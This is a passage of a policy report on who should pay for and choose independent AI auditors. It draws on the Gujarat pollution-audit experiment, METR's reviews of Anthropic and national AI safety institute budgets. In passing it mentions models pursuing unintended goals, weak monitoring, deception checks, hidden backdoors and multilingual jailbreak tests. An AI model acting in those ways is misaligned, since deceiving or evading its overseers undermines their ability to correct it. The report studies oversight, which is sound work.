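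Influence over the regulator is harder to prevent. A levy is safer than a voluntary contribution, because a developer that dislikes a finding still has to pay, and safer than a contract with a private auditor, whom the developer may be able to replace. But a company can lobby for a smaller levy, or offer to support a larger one if the office agrees to shorter reviews. Fixing the formula and the total for several years at a time would give companies fewer chances to bargain. A tax department could also collect the money, so the people judging a model would never have to ask its developer for payment.

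Legislators might also cut the office's public funding once developers started paying, leaving it with no more money than before and more dependent on the industry. Congress guarded against this at the FDA, which may collect drug fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of public money for drug reviews, adjusted for inflation. A similar rule for AI would give developers that wanted quick, predictable reviews a reason to defend the office's public funding.

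## Who should pay private auditors?

A developer can probably pay for its own audit without corrupting it if someone else chooses the auditor, sets the fee and re-checks some of the work. The best evidence comes from polluting factories in India. No frontier developer's audits work that way yet. Developers choose their outside evaluators and decide what they may see, even when donors pay for the work.

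### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an audit firm earns $4 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, so the client is worth $20 million. If a damning report brings a 30% chance of losing the client, it costs the firm $6 million on average. A falsely reassuring report costs the firm money only if someone exposes it. If exposure would cost $50 million in lost business, lying is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 12%, since 12% of $50 million is $6 million. But if the developer can't dismiss the firm or cut its fee, an honest report costs the firm nothing, and even a small chance of exposure is a reason to be honest.

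Pressure to please the client is more likely to affect small decisions, such as whether to accept the client's explanation for an odd result or ask for another week of tests, than to lead to outright falsification, since few auditors would knowingly write a false report. A firm known for requesting more tests may also lose its next contract to a less demanding competitor.

The conflict of interest is worse when the auditor sells the client other services. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case to argue that AI companies should not pay their assessors directly.

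Credit ratings show a similar pattern. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. That is only a correlation, but Duflo and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed how auditors got their work and pay.

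### The factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Plants paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200.

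The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010, alongside the inspection experiment described earlier. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
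- **Re-checks:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings just under the limit, where a false figure was less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant complying.

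The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better firms joining the new system can't fully explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants. Some cheating continued. Auditors still put 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

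The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extreme readings influenced the average, and capping the highest 1% reduced the estimated drop to 0.11 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it cut off electricity or water at about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit of an AI company may achieve much less if the report goes to an office that can't impose penalties.

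### Which part made auditors honest?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, payment from a pool, re-checks and bonuses each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately.

They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If nobody re-checks the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a secret payment from the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor will still be tempted to skip the measurements.

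The bonuses may have improved reporting. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as they began, although other changes at that time could have contributed. The extra income alone can't explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems had that money when they visited either group of plants.

Re-checks may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A college can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. A second team of AI auditors can repeat a test and compare the scores, but an audit also involves judgments, such as whether a company would notice a model trying to deceive it. If an auditor's bonus depended on agreeing with the second team, both teams might leave out an unusual concern to avoid disagreeing. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should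 be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature while methods for measuring loss-of-control risk remain unsettled and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute.

### How AI evaluators are paid now

METR gets most of its money from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. It also lists AISI among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, had earlier said that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

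The companies do give METR free use of their models, for its own research as well as for evaluations. In the post, the founder named this as a source of conflicting incentives. Free use can be worth a lot (the credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth $400,000), and a company could stop providing it after a critical report without giving a reason.

Donations can create conflicts of interest too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn has funded AI safety research for many years and may well want METR to be tough, but a financial auditor could not ignore such a link. A charity-funded evaluator also has to raise its budget repeatedly. The founder wrote in the post that fundraising limited how many people METR could recruit while pay at AI companies was soaring.

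Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, combines charity with business. It began in 2023 with philanthropic grants and has evaluated unreleased models for OpenAI and other developers. Irregular is a commercial company that tests models' hacking abilities. Its clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, and it raised $80 million from investors in 2025. No developer controls that money, but the investors expect the company to grow, which is difficult without the goodwill of a few large clients.

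The biggest sums come directly from a developer. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. They will attack its models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and study whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's $1 billion would be $200 million a year if spread evenly, 2.5 times AISI's budget and 20 times CAISI's, although much of it may go to training people and building tools.

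Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source existed yet. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns fees by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that damaged confidence in Claude could hurt its consulting work as well as its evaluation contract.

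Accenture's size gives it some protection. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so losing $200 million would reduce its revenue by 0.3%, while a small evaluator could go bankrupt if it lost its main client. But size protects the company more than the people doing the evaluation. A manager whose whole team works on the Anthropic contract has a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

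METR's work on Anthropic shows how much a developer can control without paying the evaluator. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment (pursuing goals their developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

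They could say this only because they had read the internal version of the report. It included examples, missing from the public version, that persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But they had only the internal report, so they could point out a weak argument without being able to check the data behind it. They described the review as "relatively lightweight" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments, but none to its conclusions.

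METR had far more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research than for its October review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers could see everything METR wrote in the October review, which covered a small amount of evidence, but they had to take the November assessment's account of much better evidence partly on trust. Anthropic decided both how much METR saw and how much it could publish.

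METR has still disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but added that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

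Critics doubt that this is enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at a client would normally have to stand aside. METR could reduce these conflicts of interest by assigning staff more carefully, but it can't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. In Gujarat, the researchers kept the audited companies from doing this by assigning the auditors themselves.

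Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture's team seems unlikely to meet the second condition while Anthropic is paying for its work.

### Who pays, who picks and who accredits?

Three proposals would move some of these decisions away from the developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out a general scheme for auditing frontier developers. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would stand between developers and auditors. The table compares the three proposals with audits of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

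| Arrangement | Who pays the auditor? | Who picks the auditor? | Who accredits auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Left open, with a call to explore alternatives to payment by the developer | Apparently the developer, under standard terms | A programme set up by the evaluation field, with a separate body to oversee auditors |
| Koivula and Tlaie | A fund paid for mainly by developers | The fund | Recognised accreditation bodies, once standards exist |
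| Federation of American Scientists | Developers that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |
| US company audits | The audited company | A committee of the company's board | State boards license accountants, and a national board registers and inspects audit firms |

Koivula and Tlaie give the most specific figures, suggesting that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. Five such companies would raise $50 million to $250 million a year, enough to fund the hypothetical $20 million institute at least twice over. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. A company that builds its own data centres would pay much more than a rival that rents the same computing power, even if the rival was training the more dangerous model. Basing the charge on total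 spending on computing, owned or rented, would be fairer.

The fund and the clearinghouse's fees would also be voluntary. A careless developer could stay out and hire a lenient auditor, or a member could leave after a bad report. Governments could discourage this by buying AI only from members, or make the payments compulsory, as New York has done for its supervisory office.

A fund or clearinghouse that picks the auditor comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. Random assignment is harder in AI, however, because evaluators have different skills, and a biology laboratory might be assigned to investigate loss of control. The clearinghouse could first list the teams qualified for each job and then choose among them at random, but some fields may have only two or three. Koivula and Tlaie would also make assessors move to a different developer after a set period. That prevents them from growing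 too close to a developer, but each new team would need time to learn how the developer's systems work.

Where the developer still picks its auditor, Brundage and colleagues rely on other safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms meant to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. These rules would be easier to introduce than a new fund. But Gujarat also had rules against false reports and long relationships between auditors and clients, and auditors there still invented figures.

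Accreditation can exclude unqualified auditors under any of these schemes, but only if someone knows what a good audit looks like. If the standards list only today's tests, auditors could pass newer models for which those tests are no longer adequate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and update its methods as quickly as the industry changes. The government would give final approval to its standards.

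### A charge on listed companies

The model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board, appoints its members and approves its budget. The board registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and it can fine or bar them. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025. Most of that comes from a compulsory charge on listed companies, roughly in proportion to their market value, and stockbrokers pay a smaller share.

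The charge pays for inspecting the auditors. Each company still pays for its own audit, so the reform left that part of the conflict of interest in place. Congress did ban auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

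Inspections seem to help even when the client still pays the auditor. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* looked at foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. It compared auditors in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with auditors in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. But it suggests that re-checks help on their own, which the Gujarat experiment could not show.

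They haven't made every audit reliable. The board reported that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Its inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

A similar body for AI would be cheap. With ten staff at $300,000 each, it would cost each of five developers $600,000 a year. The board's independence is limited, though. In 2025 House Republicans voted to abolish it and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan failed in the Senate.

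### Six companies, one deadline

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September 2026, will soon create more work for private auditors. On 3 December Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

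Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording would let each company choose and pay its own auditor, and presumably most will. Anthropic already works with METR, which takes no money from the company, Accenture, which the company pays, and SecureBio, a non-profit. Other companies could choose a similar mixture or hire a single commercial firm.

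The timetable makes it harder to choose well. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will have to agree on contracts before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. Even good standards for a company's controls won't settle how independent its auditor must be or what the auditor may publish. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership in September, it said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

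The contracts could still include some of the missing protections. A company could fix the fee in advance, give up its veto over publication, and promise not to dismiss its auditor for two years except for misconduct. It could also let a second evaluator re-check part of the work. These terms would not require a new law, and a company confident in its safety practices would have little to lose by agreeing to them.

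### Would government testers be better?

Private auditing makes more sense for company accounts than for frontier AI. The United States has thousands of listed companies, too many for a government office to audit, but there are only five or six frontier developers. The hypothetical institute costed earlier could test 12 models a year with 35 staff. A private firm that audited one of these developers would find it hard to replace that client, whereas a public tester doesn't need any developer's business to survive.

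Government testers can also use classified knowledge about weapons, and a legislature can give them the right to enter premises and demand documents. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government, so a bank that dislikes a finding can't end their access. The inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations permanently at power plants also work for the government.

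But a government may have political reasons to alter or withhold a report, and CAISI's closer ties to the White House have raised this fear. The Federation of American Scientists prefers accredited private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court rulings have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. The federal clearinghouse it proposes would face the same influence, but a body that only accredits and assigns auditors has fewer chances to alter a finding.

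Private auditors can also pay staff more than a government can, and they can work in several countries. Like AISI, they can't fine developers, so developers may tell them more.

A country that already has a capable institute would probably do best to have private auditors do most of the work and government testers re-check some of it. If six companies each had two audits a year, re-checking about a fifth of them would mean two or three re-checks. Three would cost $5.1 million at the hypothetical institute's average of $1.7 million per model, or about half of CAISI's present budget. Because the auditors would publish their own reports, an administration could not bury a bad result simply by telling its testers to keep quiet. A developer that had won over its auditor would still run the risk that government testers would repeat the audit.

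## How can countries with smaller budgets build capacity of their own?

A country without a leading AI developer can get most of its evidence about hacking and weapons from foreign evaluators, if they will share it. Its own money is better spent on checking what nobody abroad will check for it: how models behave in its languages, how its people use AI, and whether products obey its laws. A government can do a useful amount of this for $1 million or $2 million a year, compared with AISI's $80 million.

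### Checks that nobody else will do

A model that can break into a company network in London can also do it in Nairobi, so Kenya would learn little by repeating AISI's hacking tests. It would still need to know which version AISI tested and with which safeguards, because the product sold in Kenya may differ.

Foreign tests are less useful when the danger varies from one society to another. A widely used bias test covers race, religion, disability and several other characteristics but not caste, as Dias points out in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Indian evaluators had to rewrite the test or build new ones. For another project, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and people from affected communities.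 They produced about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes.

Foreign evaluators also won't check whether a recruitment tool sold in Brazil complies with the country's anti-discrimination laws. That work requires lawyers and access to the seller's records more than computing power.

### Two models in ten languages

The best evidence for local testing comes from a joint exercise by evaluators from eight countries and the EU, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. They translated 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), which produced more than 6,000 translations. Singapore's institute ran the tests, and a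 third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then reviewed the answers, and their verdict overrode the automated judge's when the two differed.

Across all the languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and no language's score was more than about 15% below the English one. But in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. A government that relied on the English results would have overestimated the safeguards.

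It would also have trusted automated marking too much. The human reviewers disagreed with the automated judge on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The judge often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

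English did not always score highest on acceptability. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. Some prompts also stopped making sense in another country. One prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help someone break copyright law, but the Canadian reviewers noted that the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada.

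The figures are rough because the evaluators counted only one run in each language and most languages had few reviewers. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products. The weaknesses in the method matter more, because anyone who tests a new model in English with an automated judge could still make the same mistakes.

Testing models in a local language is cheap. Suppose a country spends 20 minutes adapting each of the 699 prompts, tests 12 models a year, and has two people each spend five minutes reviewing every answer. Adapting the prompts takes 233 hours and reviewing the answers takes 1,398. At $30 an hour, the total is about $49,000, plus the cost of running the models.

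### What governments have announced

The Canadian, Australian and Japanese figures in this table come from official documents. The figures for India and Brazil come from Dias and are initial allocations for AI trust and safety.

| Country | Money announced | Recurring or one-off? | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024, and another C$50 million in June 2026 | Fixed sums | A ministry office, the National Research Council and researchers on grants |
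| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 | Recurring: A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 | A new institute inside the industry department |
| Japan | ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) | One-off, from a supplementary budget | 31 people, some of whom also have other jobs |
| Singapore | S$50 million in 2022 for the centre that became the institute | Fixed sum | Researchers at Nanyang Technological University |
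| South Korea | Comes through its host, a state research institute | Unclear | About 30 staff planned at launch |
| India | About $2 million | Initial allocation | A network of universities and research bodies |
| Brazil | About $7 million | Initial allocation | No member of the international network |
| Kenya | No separate institute | Unclear | Kenyan experts who join international tests |

The first C$50 million for Canada's institute has to last five years, which comes to about $7 million a year. Dias compares the Indian and Brazilian sums with $36.5 million for the institute in 2025, but that is roughly the whole five-year amount. The gap between Canada's institute and Brazil is therefore much smaller than the comparison suggests.

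Canada has spread its money widely. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists ten small research grants, two longer projects and 13 government projects. This lets the institute use scientists it could not afford to hire, though they may be slow to drop their own research when a new model is released. The ministry's *Question Period Note* (2026) says the second C$50 million will help the institute evaluate models and track new risks, but does not say over what period it will be spent.

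Australia has the most secure funding of the three, although the sum is modest. Its institute's budget has no end date, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. The institute got only A$3.5 million in its first financial year, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. That leaves an average of A$8.8 million a year for the next three years. The permanent budget that follows is A$7.9 million a year, a cut of about 10% even before inflation.

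It is less clear what Australia's institute can do about a company that breaks the law. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would ensure that companies comply with Australian law. But the responsible minister, Tim Ayres, later told a Senate committee that it would give advice and would not be a regulator. Other agencies would therefore have to act on its findings, and they need staff who can understand a model evaluation. In July 2026 another minister called the institute "a national testing capability", according to *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), which argued for more ambition.

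Even a rich country such as Japan can have an underfunded AI safety institute. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan from Japan's economy ministry (METI), attributes the institute's inadequate work on safety and security to weak staffing and budgets. The institute has paid companies such as NEC to build its testing tools, and it does not check models for hidden backdoors, according to Japan's Cabinet Office.

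In December 2025, the Japanese government had already drafted a broader AI plan that would double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The Prime Minister eventually wants about 200 people, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. If each cost ¥15 million a year (about $100,000), the total would be ¥3 billion, almost eight times the ¥380 million in the table. For fiscal 2026, the government requested ¥680 million for the institute and related bodies to make AI agents more secure, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. At that rate, this would pay for about 45 people if all of it went to staff.

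### Testing the Partnership on AI's advice

Dias interviewed 20 people who check AI systems in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and recommends five strategies for developing countries. A government should first decide what to check, based on a national assessment of AI risks, and then choose methods that suit its needs. It should build up skills, computing and funding. It should also set criteria for the checks through laws, guidelines or technical standards, and cooperate with other countries.

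With a small budget, Dias would start with critical uses such as health care, education and energy, and with checks on how companies manage risk. Reading a company's procedures is much cheaper than testing its model. But a company can follow good procedures and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Telugu, so a country should test at least the systems that lives depend on.

Evaluators need only modest computing power. Dias estimates that evaluating a medium or large model takes four to eight specialised chips. At the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier, running eight chips all year would cost about $140,000. Careless renting can cost far more. The most powerful machines Dias found on one cloud service cost $64,000 a month, or $768,000 a year, so an evaluator that needs one for a week should rent it only for that week.

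Existing tests are affordable too. In 2022, Stanford researchers compared 30 models on a broad set of tasks. They paid about $38,000 for access to closed models and used 19,500 chip-hours, which would cost $39,000 at the same rate of $2 an hour. India's $2 million would pay for about 26 such comparisons. But if the money had to last five years, India would have $400,000 a year, and hiring eight people at $50,000 each would leave nothing for testing.

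Dias therefore advises poorer countries to seek loans, grants or in-kind gifts from development banks, foreign governments, charities, companies and investors. Grants suit one-off work, such as translating a test or training the first reviewers. Companies and richer countries can also lend experts or computing power. Loans are harder to justify because an evaluator that doesn't charge for its work earns no revenue to repay them. None of these sources replaces a recurring budget like Australia's, even a small one, to keep staff available to evaluate new models.

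### Joint testing

Countries can share the cost of evaluation without creating a new institution. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members and has run three joint testing exercises. It began with a trial in late 2024, in which American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The teams wanted to find out whether they could work together. They expected to learn little about the model, since two of the three tests were probably too easy for it. According to Korea AISI, the results showed that they needed to agree on methods.

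In the second test, which was multilingual, Singapore's team did most of the technical work, and each of the other institutes reviewed answers in one to three languages. Canada covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Australia and Japan repeated some of the tests on their own systems. Every participant therefore got results in ten languages in return for work on a few. The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

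The network has worked best with models whose weights anyone can download. Contracts for access to unreleased models may stop an institute from sharing what it finds. The joint tests also take months, so they are better for improving methods than for deciding whether a new product is safe. Dias notes that Kenya is the only developing country in the network, although India has an institute of its own.

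### Six countries with $2 million each

A regional body would give countries a permanent laboratory as well as occasional joint projects. Suppose that six neighbouring countries each have $2 million a year. Engineers, testing software and rented chips cost at least $1.5 million, however small the country is. If the countries work separately, each has at most $0.5 million left for reviewers, local experts and lawyers. If each puts half its budget into a shared laboratory, the laboratory has $6 million a year and each country keeps $1 million for its other staff.

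| | Six separate offices | Half the money pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 6 × $1.5 million = $9 million | $6 million in one laboratory |
| Local work | 6 × $0.5 million = $3 million | 6 × $1 million = $6 million |
| Largest technical team's budget | $1.5 million | $6 million |

The total stays at $12 million, but each country has twice as much for local work, and the technical team has four times the budget that any separate team would have. The laboratory could employ 30 people at $150,000 each and run the automated tests and long agent tasks costed earlier, which come to $1.44 million for 12 models. Its spending would then total $5.94 million. It could not afford even one laboratory trial with human participants, so the six countries would still depend on others for that evidence.

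Countries sharing a laboratory would also have to agree on whose languages and products to test first. If one country left, the laboratory would lose $1 million a year, enough to pay six or seven people. Requiring two years' notice would give the laboratory time to adjust. Each country should change its law so that its regulator can use the laboratory's findings in court. Otherwise, it may have to pay for the same test twice.

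Countries can start sharing assessment work informally, as medicines regulators in southern Africa have shown. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing applications for new medicines together, while each country still made its own final decisions. A treaty organisation takes longer to set up. African governments adopted the treaty for the African Medicines Agency in 2019, it came into force in 2021, and the agency didn't get its first director-general until 2025.

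The members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have agreed on a voluntary AI guide with a template for assessing risks, and Singapore has built an AI test that covers several of the region's languages. A shared laboratory would be a much bigger step. Even the EU has made little use of the legal basis it has had for one since August 2026.

### Relying on another regulator's findings

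Medicines agencies save still more by not repeating each other's work. Under a practice called reliance, an agency gives significant weight to another agency's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. In Singapore, for example, a company can apply for a shorter review if at least two of five foreign agencies have approved its drug. The regulator aims to finish that review in 60 working days, compared with 270 for a full one. It still checks that the drug is the same one and considers whether local patients or conditions justify a different decision.

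AI evaluators have no equivalent system yet, but Canada and Britain took a small step towards one on 13 October 2026. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments promise to work on shared standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. They will also exchange information about evaluations and explore running some together. Neither has promised to accept the other's test results as grounds for a legal decision.

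To rely on a British test, a smaller country would need the full report, including the parts too sensitive to publish, and permission to ask the testers questions. AISI could provide these only if its agreement with the developer allowed it. A country that passes its own AI law could require developers to consent to such sharing as a condition of selling there. This would cost taxpayers almost nothing, although a developer might choose not to sell in a small market rather than agree.

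The country would also have to check that the product on sale matches the one AISI tested. A developer can change a chatbot's filters or instructions overnight, and a digital fingerprint of the weights won't reveal the change. The country could repeat a small sample of AISI's tests on the local product, at perhaps a few hundred dollars a time, and ask for an explanation if the scores differed.

### What has the United Nations paid for?

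In September 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a Global Fund for AI to help every country reach a basic level of skills, computing, data and access to models. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion for the fund. That month, Dias described it as still being launched and reported no pledges or payments.

A fund can spend only what donors have paid, which may be much less than its target or what they pledged. The United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014 but had paid only $1 billion when a new president stopped the payments in 2017. A government that had relied on such a pledge to hire evaluators would have had to find other money for their salaries.

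Even if the AI fund met its $3 billion target, evaluation might get little of the money. The advisory body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. Divided equally among them, the fund would provide about $25 million each. But it is also meant to pay for computing, data and training, which are popular with ministers who want more AI. If 5% went to evaluation, each country would get a one-time payment of about $1.3 million for it. Dias wants the fund to treat checking AI as one of its core purposes, which would have to happen before governments start to divide the money.

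### Donors, departures and rival needs

A country that relies on foreign donors or AI companies may find it hard to criticise them. Japan's institute has signed a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic, and Canada's government has one with Cohere, a Canadian developer. Such agreements give a small institute access it could not otherwise get, but the company can end them. Gifts are safest when the institute could manage without them. If it pays its reviewers and lawyers from the national budget and uses donated computing for extra tests, it will run fewer tests when a donor leaves but can stay open.

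Dias also warns of diplomatic pressure. The EU's AI rules provoked threats of tariffs, which most developing countries could not withstand as well as the EU can. These countries can still set conditions as customers. A health ministry that refuses to buy a chatbot until it passes a test in the local language is less likely to start a trade dispute than a government that bans it.

Emigration is a harder problem, because an engineer who learns to evaluate models in Nairobi can earn far more abroad, and the government that trained that engineer then loses its investment. A shared laboratory could pay better than a single ministry, and universities could let their staff evaluate models part-time, but neither would match a frontier developer's salary. Local reviewers are easier to keep, because a nurse or lawyer who checks answers in Kiswahili for a few hours a week already has a career at home.

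The strongest objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. Dias accepts that hunger and ethnic violence come first in the poorest countries. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an Australian opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, calls A$100 million a year "a rounding error" in a national budget of A$735 billion, and it would be only 0.014% of the total. But for a poor country with a budget of $2 billion, a $2 million institute would take 0.1%, about seven times that share, and the same money could pay 400 nurses $5,000 a year.

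The poorest countries probably shouldn't set up an institute. They could begin by testing the AI systems their ministries already buy. If a health ministry spends $5 million on a system to advise patients, it could set aside 1%, or $50,000, for local nurses and doctors to test it first, and withhold the final payment until the seller has fixed the problems they find.
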